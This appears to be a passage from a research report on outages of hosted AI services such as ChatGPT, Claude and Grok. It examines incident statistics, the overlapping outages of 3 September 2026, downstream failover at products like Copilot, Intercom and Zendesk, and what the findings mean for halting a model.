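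Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) confirms that the total of 3.7 million reports includes the two cloud platforms as well as AI services. Failures at AWS and Azure in October 2025 produced about 411,000 reports between them. Some reports are probably also missing, because people had trouble submitting them when a Cloudflare failure disrupted both ChatGPT and Downdetector. Pingoru's *Ookla incident* (2025) records that Downdetector worked badly for 22 hours from 18 November 2025.

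### Incident logs at Microsoft

Engineers' logs include faults that never appear on a status page. Ranganathan and colleagues studied 156 severe incidents between April and June 2025 on the Microsoft platform described earlier, which runs models such as Meta's Llama 2. Five engineers used a written rulebook to sort the incidents by cause. To test the rulebook, the team labelled 31 of the incidents a second time, and the two sets of labels agreed in about 90% of cases.

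| Cause | Share of incidents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 60% | Timeouts, exhausted resources, crashes |
| Infrastructure | 20% | Faulty machines, wrong deployment templates |
| Model configuration | 16% | Missing or incorrect request headers |
| Operations | 4% | Faulty rollouts, badly set alerts |

These causes differ from those in OpenAI's long post-mortems, where failures in control planes, routing and databases caused most of the disruption. The difference is probably because companies choose which faults to explain publicly. Engineers see many inference engine crashes, but a crash usually takes down only one model, so companies have little reason to explain it to the public.

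The figures on scope support this reading. About 96% of the incidents (150 of 156) affected only one endpoint, an address at which the platform accepts requests. Ranganathan and colleagues take this as a sign that the platform contains faults well.

However, the sample may leave out the worst incidents. Microsoft grades incidents from 0, the most critical, to 4, and all 156 were graded 2 or 2.5. A 2.5 is as harmful as a 2, but engineers resolved it during business hours. Either nothing more critical happened in those three months or the study left it out. An outage of the whole platform would presumably have been graded 0 or 1, so the 96% cannot show how rare such an outage is.

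Automatic monitors caught 74% of the incidents before a customer reported them. An earlier Microsoft study, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), found a lower share for generative AI services. It compared incidents in those services with incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services from June 2020 to February 2024. People rather than monitors detected 38.3% of the AI incidents, against 13.7% of the others. The monitors also raised more false alarms about AI services (11.0% against 3.8%). Detection may have improved since, but the two studies' figures are not directly comparable because the earlier sample included minor incidents and many services still in development or preview.

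Chen and colleagues also sorted the severe AI incidents by what went wrong. In about half, the service became slow or failed to answer some requests. In 35.7%, an attempt to deploy or fine-tune a model, or to set up the resources it needed, failed. In the remaining 14.5%, the service returned answers without reporting an error, but the answers were bad or a content filter had malfunctioned. A monitor that watches error codes would miss these. It could also miss some ordinary failures. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that some companies hosting openly available models send a success code with a reply that is empty or contains an error message.

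Many incidents ended without a repair. Engineers took no action beyond monitoring in 48% of the cases that Ranganathan and colleagues studied, and about a fifth of the severe incidents in the earlier study resolved on their own.

### How long failures last

Chu and colleagues measured recovery from the first notice on the status page to the notice that the incident was over. The median was 1.32 hours for ChatGPT, 1.23 for OpenAI's API, 0.93 for Claude and 0.77 for Anthropic's API. The means were higher, between 2.5 and 3.7 hours, because a few very long incidents pulled them up. At all three companies more than 90% of incidents ended within ten hours, but about 6% of OpenAI's and 8% of Anthropic's lasted more than a day.

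In a major ChatGPT outage on 10 April 2024, complaints began to rise at about 17:30 UTC, and OpenAI announced an investigation at 17:56. Engineers identified the problem at 20:39, released a fix ten minutes later and closed the incident at 20:56. The official length of three hours starts at the announcement, so it leaves out roughly the first 26 minutes. Finding the cause took up almost all of the three hours. In most incidents, though, the longest stage was the last one, checking that the fix worked. For ChatGPT, this stage made up 68% of the recorded time on average, and many users probably had normal service again during it.

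User reports suggest that outages last a similar time. Outage.Report gave an average of 61 minutes for 22 ChatGPT incidents in the 12 months to 3 September 2026, although its dated list for those months has only 14 entries. For Claude it counted 17 incidents in the 12 months to 24 August, averaging 49 minutes and totalling about 14 hours. Anthropic's own percentage implies nearly as many hours of outage for claude.ai in only 90 days. During much of the time that Anthropic counts as outage, the problem is apparently too mild, or affects too few people, to noticeably increase complaints.

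Other measurements are much longer. Pingoru put the typical OpenAI incident in 2026 at eight hours and the typical claude.ai incident at four. Chu and colleagues also counted minor incidents, so the gap may mean that companies now post more small faults and take longer to close the reports. At Microsoft, a quarter of severe incidents took more than 32 hours to mitigate in April 2025 and more than 49 in May. Ranganathan and colleagues attribute the increase to manual repairs. A single faulty endpoint may stay listed as an incident for two days while the rest of the platform works normally.

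In the study by Chen and colleagues, AI incidents also took about 72% longer to mitigate, on average, than other cloud incidents. The study gives the average times as 1.12 and 0.65 of an undisclosed unit because Microsoft does not let its researchers publish the actual times.

Failures are frequent as well as short. Chu and colleagues found an average of four days between ChatGPT incidents and just under five between Claude incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had far more incidents on weekdays, and incidents at every service peaked between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time. Outages therefore tend to coincide with busy hours, which makes them harder to use as natural experiments.

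### How rare a complete stop is

Most outages are partial. Chu and colleagues followed eight services and found that 240 of 339 outages (71%) affected only a minority of users, counting an event once for each service it hit. Major outages made up 28 of ChatGPT's 70 outages but only two of Claude's 30. On its worst day, ChatGPT had a weighted availability of 77%, equivalent to a full outage of five and a half hours. None of the eight services had a major outage that lasted a whole day.

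A fault can affect every product without stopping any of them completely. About 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three of its services studied, while 8% of OpenAI's affected all four of its services. Anthropic's products evidently shared more components, but nearly all of their outages were partial.

Anthropic has since had at least two broad failures that came closer to a full stop. On 28 April 2026, users could not reach claude.ai, and the API and Claude Code rejected more requests than usual because of authentication errors. Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026) lists six affected products, including the version for governments, and gives a duration of 78 minutes. The phrase "elevated errors" suggests that some API requests still succeeded. In the other failure, on 3 October 2025, all services were back about two hours and 20 minutes after the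 first notice, according to Anthropic's *Claude.ai, Claude Code, API, and console are experiencing degraded service* (2025). Anthropic did not publish the share of requests that failed in either case.

Without those shares, nobody outside the companies can count complete stops exactly, but the older data give a rough upper limit for OpenAI. Its API had 26 major outages in 43 months, or about seven a year. Outages that hit most users of all OpenAI's products at once cannot have been more frequent than that, and were probably much rarer, since few incidents reached every product. Anthropic's API had no major outage in the 14 months that Chu and colleagues covered. None of these records contains a confirmed case of every request to a large provider failing worldwide.

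The longest outages were far from complete. The longest ChatGPT outage in Outage.Report's record, on 10 June 2025, lasted ten hours and 47 minutes, or more than 15 hours by OpenAI's account. Even at its peak, about two thirds of ChatGPT requests succeeded. The broad failures at Anthropic ended within two and a half hours, and OpenAI's broad failure of December 2024 ended within about four and a half. A typical incident lasts about an hour. Some last for days, but the multi-day incidents that Anthropic and Microsoft describe in any detail involved a single feature or endpoint, and most users could keep working.

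## Overlapping outages: whether rival services and other hosts of a model stop together

When ChatGPT goes down, users can usually switch to Claude or Gemini, unless those fail at the same time. Rival services might fail together because they depend on the same supplier, because users of a failed service overload the next one, or by coincidence. The cause matters for halting a model because a shared supplier might be able to interrupt several companies' models at once, while a coincidental overlap doesn't mean that anyone could.

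### The morning of 3 September 2026

The outages of Claude, Grok and ChatGPT on 3 September 2026 are the best-documented overlap. The table gives the times and causes that the companies posted or told reporters, most of which WIRED collected. All times are Pacific.

| Service | Start | End | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 6:30 a.m. | 10:05 a.m. | An outage at a data centre in Memphis |
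| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 a.m. | 8:17 a.m. | A routing error |

Claude did not stop completely during the outage. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's notices, which list versions of Mythos, Fable and two generations of Opus as affected. Anthropic announced at 6:41 that its engineers had identified the cause, and by 8:25 only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still had more errors than usual. Haiku seemed unaffected, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are down for thousands of users right now*. Gizmodo's *All the major AI chatbots are experiencing outages right now* quotes a spokesperson who described the problem as a "partial outage" of the Claude apps and the API but did not say which infrastructure had failed.

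Grok's failure was broader, affecting the website, the phone apps, the version on the social network X and the APIs in both the eastern and western United States. SpaceXAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, blamed "an outage at our Memphis compute center" and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) notes that the company did not name the partners or the fault in Memphis.

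OpenAI's times are less certain. A spokesperson told WIRED that engineers had applied a fix by 8:17. But according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), the company did not announce a mitigation on its status page until 8:50, and it closed the incident at 9:55. Xinhua found a second period of errors on the status page, which may explain some of the difference. The incident affected 15 components of ChatGPT and four of Codex. OpenAI warned that some people who controlled Codex from a phone might have to pair the phone again.

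The length of the overlap depends on which of OpenAI's times one uses. In *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, Ticong (2026) compared the companies' incident records and calculated that all three services had problems at once for 93 minutes, from 7:43 to 9:16. If ChatGPT recovered at 8:17, the overlap was only 34 minutes. For much of the longer period, only two Claude models had problems.

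Google's Gemini probably kept working. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that Google never acknowledged an outage. The roughly 500 complaints on Downdetector could have come partly from people who had just switched to Gemini or who blamed the wrong product.

### Azure, Cloudflare and Memphis

Several reports blamed Microsoft's Azure cloud that morning. Mathrubhumi, citing the technology site 9to5Google, wrote that all three services relied heavily on Azure, and that engineers and users suspected a fault in a regional computing cluster, a network layer or an identity service. The Express Tribune's *Major AI platforms suffer outages* (2026) describes a disruption to Microsoft's Exchange Online email and several other office services at about the same time, which may have made the Azure explanation more convincing.

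The available records do not support the idea that a fault at a shared provider stopped the three AI services. Notebookcheck checked Azure's status history the next day and found no entry for the East US region, where many reports had placed the fault. Amazon and Google reported no cloud outages either. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports that Cloudflare, another early suspect, said its services were "operating normally". The missing Azure entry is weaker evidence than Cloudflare's denial, because companies leave some faults off their status pages. A Cloudflare failure large enough to stop three AI services would also have broken many unrelated websites, and people would have noticed.

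The Memphis outage is a better candidate for a link between Grok and Claude. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent "all of the compute capacity" at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) gives the price as $1.25 billion a month. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks data centres, cites a figure of more than 220,000 GPUs for the site and assumes that Anthropic was using it by the start of June.

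Much of what happened fits the loss of the Memphis site. Claude and Grok began to fail within about seven minutes of each other. According to an AI-written summary by IsDown, Claude users received error code 529, which means that a service is overloaded. A company that lost some of its machines would produce such errors as the rest became overloaded. Anthropic also uses machines from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so losing Memphis would have left it short of capacity without stopping Claude altogether. It could then have recovered before Grok did by moving work elsewhere.

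However, the lease also poses a problem for this explanation. If Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, Grok presumably runs somewhere else. SpaceXAI trains Grok at Colossus 2, a separate Memphis data centre described in Scientific American. A fault inside either site would not obviously affect both services. One fault could affect both only if the sites shared something that failed, such as a power or network connection, or if one of the companies used both sites. Constantin reports that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of delays and mismatched chips, which makes it less likely that Grok depended on both.

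The apology to "compute partners" doesn't settle the matter, since SpaceX had other customers. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* lists Google, which had a contract for GPUs due by the end of September, and Cursor, which makes a programming tool and trained a model at Colossus 2. Notebookcheck points out that six days earlier Anthropic had blamed a different fault on "an issue with an upstream cloud provider", but on 3 September it mentioned no supplier. Either no supplier was at fault or Anthropic preferred not to name one.

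### Whether users overloaded ChatGPT

ChatGPT began to fail 80 minutes after Claude. According to ITPro, some users on X suggested that people who had lost Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing is consistent with this, but OpenAI blamed a routing error and did not mention demand. A routing error can send requests to too few machines, so extra traffic could have made the error's effects worse.

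The services' sizes also count against the theory. Suppose ChatGPT normally handles ten times as many requests as a smaller rival. If the rival fails and half of its requests move to ChatGPT, ChatGPT's load rises by 5%. If ChatGPT fails and half of its requests move to the rival, the rival's load rises by 500%. Crowding is therefore much more likely to break a small service after a large one fails than the reverse. But on 3 September the largest service failed last.

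### How much overlap chance would produce

If services fail independently, they should rarely be down together. As a first illustration, suppose that each of three services is down 1% of the time, for reasons unconnected with the others. The share of time in which all three are down is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so all three would be down together for about 32 seconds a year.

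A small shared weakness changes the result a great deal. For the second illustration, take two services with 99% availability, each down for 87.6 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down for 1% of 1% of the year, or about 0.9 hours. Now suppose that a tenth of each service's downtime has a common cause, one fault that brings down both. With u for the share of time each service is down and β for the part of its downtime that is shared, the overlap is approximately

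both down = βu + ((1 − β)u)²

The first term, the shared downtime, is 8.8 hours a year. The second, the chance overlap of the remaining failures, adds 0.7 hours. Both services are therefore down at once for about 9.5 hours a year, more than ten times as long as if their failures were independent, although each service is as reliable as before. Even if they share only a hundredth of their downtime, the overlap is 1.7 hours, roughly double the figure for independent failures. A customer who pays for two services and multiplies their failure rates will expect far too much from the second one unless the two share almost no downtime.

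The same method, applied to the companies' published uptime figures, gives a rough test of whether the overlap on 3 September was a coincidence. For the 90 days to 4 September, the companies reported uptime of 99.40% for claude.ai and 99.64% for ChatGPT. If all the downtime came from complete, independent outages, the two services would have been down together for just under three minutes. Their outages overlapped for at least 34 minutes on the morning of 3 September alone.

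But the percentages probably understate how often each service has problems. If every outage were partial, with the usual weight of 0.3, the expected overlap would be (1 ÷ 0.3)² times as long, or about 31 minutes. Outages also cluster in working hours. If two services failed only during the same 40 hours of each week, chance overlaps would be about four times as long as if the failures were spread evenly, even with no shared equipment. So a half-hour overlap of partial outages at two large companies is unremarkable.

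The start times are more informative about a possible link between Claude and Grok. In the records that Chu and colleagues studied, up to August 2024, Claude had an incident slightly more often than once every five days. At that rate, the chance that an unrelated Claude incident would begin within seven minutes either side of a given Grok failure is about one in 500. If Claude now has an incident every day, the chance is about one in 100. This is some evidence for a shared cause, but it isn't strong, because notices only approximate when faults began and anyone who looks through years of outages will find a few striking coincidences. Anthropic also logged a separate 19-minute fault in Claude Sonnet 5 that began at 5:37 a.m., almost an hour before Grok's trouble. If that was an early sign of the same problem, the problem probably did not start with the Memphis outage.

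Coincidence is the simplest explanation for ChatGPT's failure, given the cause OpenAI stated and how often it logs incidents. OpenAI logged 36 in July and 19 in August, according to Notebookcheck. If incidents began at random times, the chance that at least one would start during Claude's outage of almost three hours would be about 13% at July's rate and 7% at August's. The chance would be higher on a weekday morning, but many logged incidents are much smaller than this one, so the chance of a comparable failure is lower.

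A common cause for the Claude and Grok outages is plausible but unconfirmed. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that without an established cause, customers cannot judge how concentrated their dependence is or how likely the overlap is to happen again.

### Earlier overlaps

The overlapping outages of 4 June 2024 look more like the result of too many users. ChatGPT had just recovered from an overnight outage when it failed again at 7:33 a.m. Pacific time. It was down until 10:17, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024). Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity also had trouble that morning but recovered sooner. Kowatek's *AI apocalypse?* quotes Perplexity's error page, where the company said it was getting a lot of questions and had "reached our capacity".

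ChatGPT, the largest service, failed first this time and smaller ones followed, which is the order we would expect if its users had switched to the others and overloaded them. Perplexity also cited demand in its message. But ChatGPT's page said it was at capacity too, while OpenAI was still investigating the fault. A company may show the same page for any failure, so the wording doesn't reliably indicate the cause. Minute-by-minute traffic figures would settle the question, because if crowding was the cause, traffic to Claude and Perplexity should have surged just after ChatGPT failed.

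Shared suppliers caused the clearest overlaps, which also affected services outside AI. The Cloudflare failure of 18 November 2025 disrupted ChatGPT and Downdetector, two otherwise unrelated services that shared it as a supplier. In October 2025 both AWS and Azure had large failures. ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained* traces the Azure failure to a configuration fault in Azure Front Door, a network that delivers web content to users. The trouble began at 15:45 UTC. Staff noticed within 20 minutes, began a manual recovery three hours after the start and finished by midnight. As in the AWS failure, the disruption spread because so many other services depended on the failed system.

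A fault at a supplier may not affect all its customers, because they use different regions and components. The supplier faults that disrupted OpenAI's services on 19 and 23 July 2026, for example, each began in a single region. OpenAI did not name the supplier in the second case, but it may well have been Microsoft, since Notebookcheck found that Microsoft had published a review of a fault in Azure's West US region dated the same day.

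A single overlap can fit more than one of these categories. On 3 September, Claude and Grok may have shared a supplier while ChatGPT failed by coincidence. A shared fault can also lead to crowding, because people who lose two services at once have fewer alternatives. The distinction matters little to users at the time. Duke University's IT office was dealing with faults in both ChatGPT and Claude on the morning of 3 September, according to Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), and its users had lost both services whether or not the faults were connected.

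### One model on several hosts

A model can also keep running when its developer's service goes down, if another company hosts a copy. Anthropic sells access to Claude directly, but Claude is also available through Amazon Bedrock (Amazon's service for renting AI models), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Azure also offers OpenAI's models. A cloud company that hosts a model usually has its own login system, routing and model servers, so a fault in one of Anthropic's systems should not automatically stop the copy on Bedrock.

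The outage of 18 September 2025 shows why it is hard to confirm from a developer's notices whether other hosts of a model stopped too. Errors began at 12:35 p.m. Pacific time and affected every Claude model except Sonnet 4, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025). Error rates were back to normal for all models by 1:40 p.m. Anthropic listed only its own products as affected: its chat website, developer console, API and Claude Code. Amazon would be the one to report a failure at Bedrock, so Bedrock's absence from the list does not show whether it was working.

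Nearly all of the company's models failed at once in that outage, so the fault was probably in something they share, such as routing or authentication, rather than in one model's weights. Other hosts have their own versions of those systems, so most of the copies on Bedrock, Google Cloud and Azure probably kept working. This is an inference from how such services are normally built, and testing it would require success rates for the same model on each host over the same hour.

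Some faults could still stop several hosts together. Defective weights, or faulty software that the developer supplies to every host, would cause trouble wherever they were installed, although hosts that updated later might escape. A more likely problem is that two hosts use the same data centers. Anthropic rents machines from Amazon, so a failure in one Amazon region could affect both Anthropic's own API and Bedrock. A customer with a contract for each might believe they had two independent sources of Claude when much of their downtime was shared.

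An outage at one host could also overload another host of the same model, probably more easily than it could overload a rival service. A developer who moves from Anthropic's API to Bedrock can keep the same model and most of the same instructions, so switching takes little work. If many customers automatically fail over to the same second host, their requests will all arrive within seconds of the first failure. The second host would need a lot of spare capacity to absorb them, and idle GPUs are expensive.

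### One switch or several

These overlaps are not evidence of a single switch that could stop the whole AI industry. In the most striking case, on 3 September, Gemini apparently kept working, as did some Claude models. The companies also restored their services separately, with Grok returning almost 50 minutes after Claude. Each company has its own central controls, so a routing change at OpenAI does not affect Anthropic's machines.

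However, AI companies share points of failure that nobody designed as off switches. A network company such as Cloudflare can cut users off from several models at once, and a cloud company can stop the machines in a region where several AI companies rent space. Either would be a crude way to halt a particular model, because it would also disrupt unrelated services, and the developer could probably move the work elsewhere. If the Memphis outage did reach Anthropic, losing one of its largest data centres caused less than three hours of partial disruption.

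Anyone who wanted to halt models through shared infrastructure would first have to identify it. Notebookcheck warns that outsiders can hardly tell which services share infrastructure, and contracts and site descriptions published over months still do not show whether Claude and Grok had a common fault that morning. Suppliers know which companies rent their machines, but they may not know which models a customer runs on them or how quickly the customer could move the work elsewhere. If several companies host the same model, each of them would also have to act to stop it deliberately.

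## Incident reports from products and teams that depend on a model

Many people use a hosted model through another company's product, such as a programming tool, a customer-service chat or a medical note-taker. When the model stops, the effect on them depends on how the product handles failed calls to it. Some of the companies behind these products publish incident reports, which usually give times and causes but seldom describe what happened to the customers' work.

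### Copilot and Cursor

GitHub Copilot is a programming assistant that offers models from several companies. On 13 January 2026, from 09:25 to 10:11 UTC, an average of 18% of requests to it returned errors, and at the worst moments all of them did. Over those 46 minutes, the errors were equivalent to about eight minutes of full outage.

A configuration error during a model update caused the main outage, according to GitHub (2026), and engineers ended it by reversing the change. Problems with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model delayed Copilot's full recovery until 10:46. Those problems account for the last 35 minutes at most, so the incident is mainly evidence about GitHub's own software. A user whose assistant stops responding cannot easily tell whether GitHub's software or OpenAI's model has failed.

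A model provider did cause the trouble at Cursor, another programming tool, on 3 September 2026. In notices reproduced in Pingoru's *Elevated errors for Anthropic Models* (2026), Cursor attributed errors in five Claude models between 14:17 and 16:31 UTC to Anthropic. Anthropic dated its own outage from 13:23 to 16:16, so Cursor posted its first notice 54 minutes after Claude began to fail. The errors affected Cursor's editor and its automations, which run without a person watching. Someone using the editor could pick another model from the menu, but an automation could switch models only if its owner had planned for it.

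Those notices do not mention Grok, although Grok was down for much of the same time. The closest Grok problem in Cursor's log came a day and a half earlier, when Grok 4.6 Fast and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 worked badly for a little over two hours (Pingoru's *Investigating service degradation* (2026)).

### Four outcomes for a downstream product

When a model or its host fails, a product that depends on it may stop working, lose a feature, queue work until the model returns, or switch to another model.

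Accurx Scribe, which turns recordings of medical consultations into written notes, stopped for 95 minutes on the morning of Monday 27 April 2026. Accurx (2026) traced the fault to Tandem Health, the supplier that powers Scribe. A change at Tandem had increased the memory its database needed for each request. When demand rose that morning, the database ran out of memory, and the sign-in system that relied on it began issuing invalid credentials. The model itself may have been working throughout. Clinicians went back to typing their notes. Recordings that had already started continued, and clinicians who kept the browser tab open could still get a note later.

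Copilot requests to Claude Opus 4.8 failed for 55 minutes on 16 June 2026 because of a fault at a model provider. GitHub (2026) reported that the other models kept working and that Copilot displayed a message about the problem. Users with no strong preference between models probably needed only a few clicks to switch to another.

On 12 February 2026, a fault in Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service stopped DAX Copilot and Dragon Copilot, which write summaries of doctors' consultations. Pingoru's *Nuance incident* (2026) reproduces the incident notices. New consultations were being summarised normally by 22:12 UTC that day, but engineers had to reprocess the backlog of recordings that doctors had made during the fault. Reprocessing was about 90% complete the next afternoon, and Microsoft closed the incident on 17 February. Doctors who needed a summary sooner could add a short recording to the consultation,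 which sometimes triggered delivery.

Accurx Scribe also queued its work in a later outage. On 29 May, a failure at Azure stopped it from generating notes, but clinicians could still record consultations, and Accurx stored the recordings (IsDown's *Investigating performance degradation with Accurx Scribe* (2026)). The product had stopped in April because that fault was in sign-in, and users had to sign in before they could record.

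Queues suit short stops. Suppose work arrives at a rate λ and the restored service can process it at a higher rate μ. After a stop of length D, the time needed to clear the backlog is

clearing time = λD / (μ − λ)

If the service can handle a quarter more work than usually arrives, the backlog from an eight-hour stop takes 32 hours to clear, and the backlog from a month's stop takes four months. Much of the work would lose its value long before then. For example, a doctor may need the notes at the patient's next appointment.

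During the OpenAI outage on 10 June 2025, Fin, a customer-service agent made by the software company Intercom, was slow and returned errors from 08:55 to 09:13 UTC. Intercom then moved Fin to another provider, according to Intercom's *Fin AI Agent degraded performance* (2025). OpenAI's disruption lasted more than 15 hours, so Fin's customers avoided nearly all of it.

Zendesk, which also sells customer-service software, reported errors in its applications that use OpenAI's models for about 33 hours, from 07:14 UTC that day until 16:24 the next. Zendesk (2025) wrote that its engineers did not intervene because the fault was at OpenAI. The 33 hours probably overstate the disruption, since OpenAI dated its full recovery about 18 hours before Zendesk received confirmation and closed the incident. Even so, the fault affected Zendesk's customers for at least several hours and Fin's for only 18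 minutes, mostly because Intercom had a substitute ready.

The OpenAI outage of December 2024 had already disrupted both companies six months earlier. Two other Intercom features were still returning errors two and a half hours after they began to fail (IsDown's *Increased error rate for Copilot and Custom Answers* (2024)). Zendesk's AI features had trouble for almost seven hours, about two and a half hours longer than OpenAI's own services. Zendesk then planned fallbacks for its critical AI features (Zendesk 2024), but evidently not all of its products had one by June 2025.

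### How failover works

Salesforce sells Agentforce, a product that companies use to build AI agents. Its undated article *When LLMs Go Down, Ensure Your Agents Stay Up* describes a failover system that moves requests from OpenAI's servers to the same model on Azure. It works roughly as follows:

1. Agentforce sends a request to OpenAI and starts a timer.
2. If no answer arrives within the time limit, it sends a second request while the first is still running. It uses whichever answer comes first and cancels the other request.
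3. If a request fails with an error code, Agentforce retries it on Azure.
4. If at least 40% of requests to OpenAI fail within 60 seconds, a circuit breaker cuts OpenAI off and sends all traffic to Azure, so no user has to wait for a first attempt that will probably fail.
5. After 20 minutes, traffic returns to OpenAI if it has recovered. The wait keeps traffic from switching back and forth during a partial recovery.

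The time limit matters because a request that hangs can do more damage than one that fails at once. On 4 June 2026 an incompatible software update broke Copilot's code reviews. About 36,800 review requests failed, many only after running until they timed out. GitHub reported that the leftover work took another hour to clear after new reviews had returned to normal.

A cut-off at a 40% error rate might not activate during a long partial outage. The error rate in OpenAI's API peaked at 25% in June 2025, and Copilot's averaged 18% in January 2026. In such cases, retrying individual requests resolves most of the failures, and users may notice only that some answers are slow. A reply that arrives with a success code but contains no answer might not trigger a retry.

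*Running a Reliable Service over Unreliable Parts* (Bhatt, 2025), by an Intercom engineer, explains that Intercom's system can send a request for Claude Sonnet 4 to Anthropic, Amazon or Google. If none of them can serve it, the system sends the request to a similarly capable GPT model. Intercom promises its customers that Fin will work 99.8% of the time each month, which allows about 86 minutes of failure.

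Failover can keep a model in use after a deliberate halt if a copy runs elsewhere. Agentforce moves a request to Azure after a server error, and also after a 401 (the caller has not proved its identity), a 403 (the server refuses access) or a 404 (the requested item does not exist). A customer might receive any of these three codes after a provider withdrew a model on purpose. Agentforce would treat the withdrawal as a fault and send the request to the copy on Azure, so a halt on OpenAI's servers alone would leave the model running for Agentforce's users.

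The second effect is that if every host stops the model, a system like Intercom's would switch to a different one and the customer-service conversations would continue. This makes halting one dangerous model much less disruptive, because few users lose anything they need. It would also make it harder to stop AI from doing a particular kind of work, because all the substitutes would have to be stopped too.

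A downstream company can also withdraw models from its own product. On 17 June 2026 an invalid configuration at GitHub made most of Copilot's most advanced chat models unavailable in all regions for 54 minutes, although nothing was wrong at the companies that supply them. GitHub could presumably remove a model from Copilot deliberately in the same way, whether or not its developer agreed.

### Why a substitute can fail

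A second model may not do the job as well as the first. Developers usually adjust a prompt, the written instructions that a program sends with each request, until one model reliably gives the answers they need. Another model may follow the same instructions differently. The program may crash if the new model returns a table instead of the expected list. The new model may also judge a borderline refund request differently without anyone noticing. After the Claude outage of 2 June 2026, the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) advised companies to test their systems continuously with every model they might switch to. It warned that this makes systems more complex, and suggested running the same model through another host as one way to avoid the problem.

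Some substitutes lack features. When a network fault cut the medical note-taker Nabla off from the Azure services it used for transcription, engineers switched to a version that did not need Azure. According to an undated notice from Nabla, that version supported only English and French as the main language of a consultation and did not work if the user had set a second language.

The substitute may also have too little capacity. Suppose a product sends 80% of its requests to one host and 20% to another, which has agreed to handle up to 40% of the total. If the first host fails, the second can take only another 20%, and the remaining 60% of requests fail. Bhatt writes that Intercom keeps enough capacity in reserve for two to three times Fin's normal traffic, but such reserves are hard to get. A small company probably could not negotiate the same terms.

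Failover can also complete without fixing the problem. On 28 August 2026 a power fault at a data centre stopped some users of DAX Copilot and Dragon Copilot from opening their summaries. Microsoft moved the service to backup infrastructure, but the problem continued, and engineers moved it back once the data centre had recovered (IsDown's *Possible DAX/Dragon Copilot Impact* (2026)). The disruption lasted about eight hours. Microsoft did not explain why the backup did not help. It may have depended on something in the damaged data centre. Bhatt also mentions this risk when he warns that an outage can affect several hosts of a model at once.

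Companies find such weaknesses by using their backups. Bhatt writes that Intercom has not needed to stage test failures because real outages test its system often enough. He expects that to change as providers become more reliable, and suggests that Intercom could then cause controlled outages itself. Without such tests, a company may be less prepared for a long stop after several years with few outages than it was when its provider failed every week.

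The simplest substitute contains no AI. On 13 February 2025 some AI agents that ran on Zendesk's software failed for about two hours, including the one on its own support page. Zendesk (2025) replaced that one with a web form. A form can collect any number of questions, but somebody still has to answer them. Bhatt reports that Fin resolves up to 70% of customers' conversations and that an outage can overwhelm their support teams. If AI handles a share a of conversations and the staff handle the rest, losing the AI multiplies the staff's work by

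1 / (1 − a)

If an AI that handles 50% of customer questions stops, the staff's work doubles. At 70% it more than triples, and at 90% it grows tenfold. A company that cut its staff as the AI improved would find each further step harder to reverse. This is a concrete example of the dependence reply, although customers can put off some questions and a company can hire people if the stop lasts long enough.

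### What people did while they waited

Press reports on the Claude outages of early 2026 mostly describe developers who waited. On 3 February, Claude Code users received error messages until Anthropic applied a fix about 20 minutes after identifying the problem. *Claude Code was down, forcing developers to take a long coffee break* (Warren, 2026) describes people staring at their screens. Setting up another tool could take longer than such a short outage, so waiting was sensible and does not show that the developers could not work without Claude.

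Three weeks later, on 24 February, Claude failed again. NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* reports a startup founder's claim that the outage cut productivity in Silicon Valley by 90%. The founder could not have measured this, and the figure is best read as a joke or a boast about how much the industry uses Claude. The article also mentions more than 4,700 error reports, which show that many people noticed the outage but don't measure how much work they lost.

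On 2 March, some people probably avoided the disruption by using Claude through other software. Anthropic first reported that the API was working and that the problem affected its website and login, then found that some API functions were failing too (Geo News, 2026).

Evidence that people changed models is weaker. Manraj (2025), in *What the ChatGPT Outage Reveals About How Workers Use It*, quotes Dev Nag, who runs the customer-service AI company QueryPal. Nag claimed that during the June 2025 outage users moved easily between ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini, and that many permanently added a backup tool. The article cites a reported rise in searches for rival products, but searching for a product doesn't mean that someone switched to it or that it did the job. None of these accounts gives the number of people who waited, turned to other work or changed models.

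Jokes are the most common record of how users reacted to outages. During the June 2026 outage, people joked about engineers having to "actually write code" again, according to Thoughtworks. *Developers joke about “coding like cavemen” as AI service suffers major outage* collects similar remarks from a Claude outage in September 2025. One user recalled a joke from an earlier outage about having to "use my brain again". Such remarks are good evidence that a tool had become part of people's routine. They are poor evidence that people could not work without it, because a joke about having forgotten how to program is funny partly because the author can still do it.

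The people who post about an outage are also unrepresentative of users as a whole. Someone who is bored without the tool has time to write on a forum, someone who quickly switches to another model has no reason to, and someone with a deadline may be too busy. A count of complaints therefore cannot show what share of users were badly affected, and it may miss those affected most.

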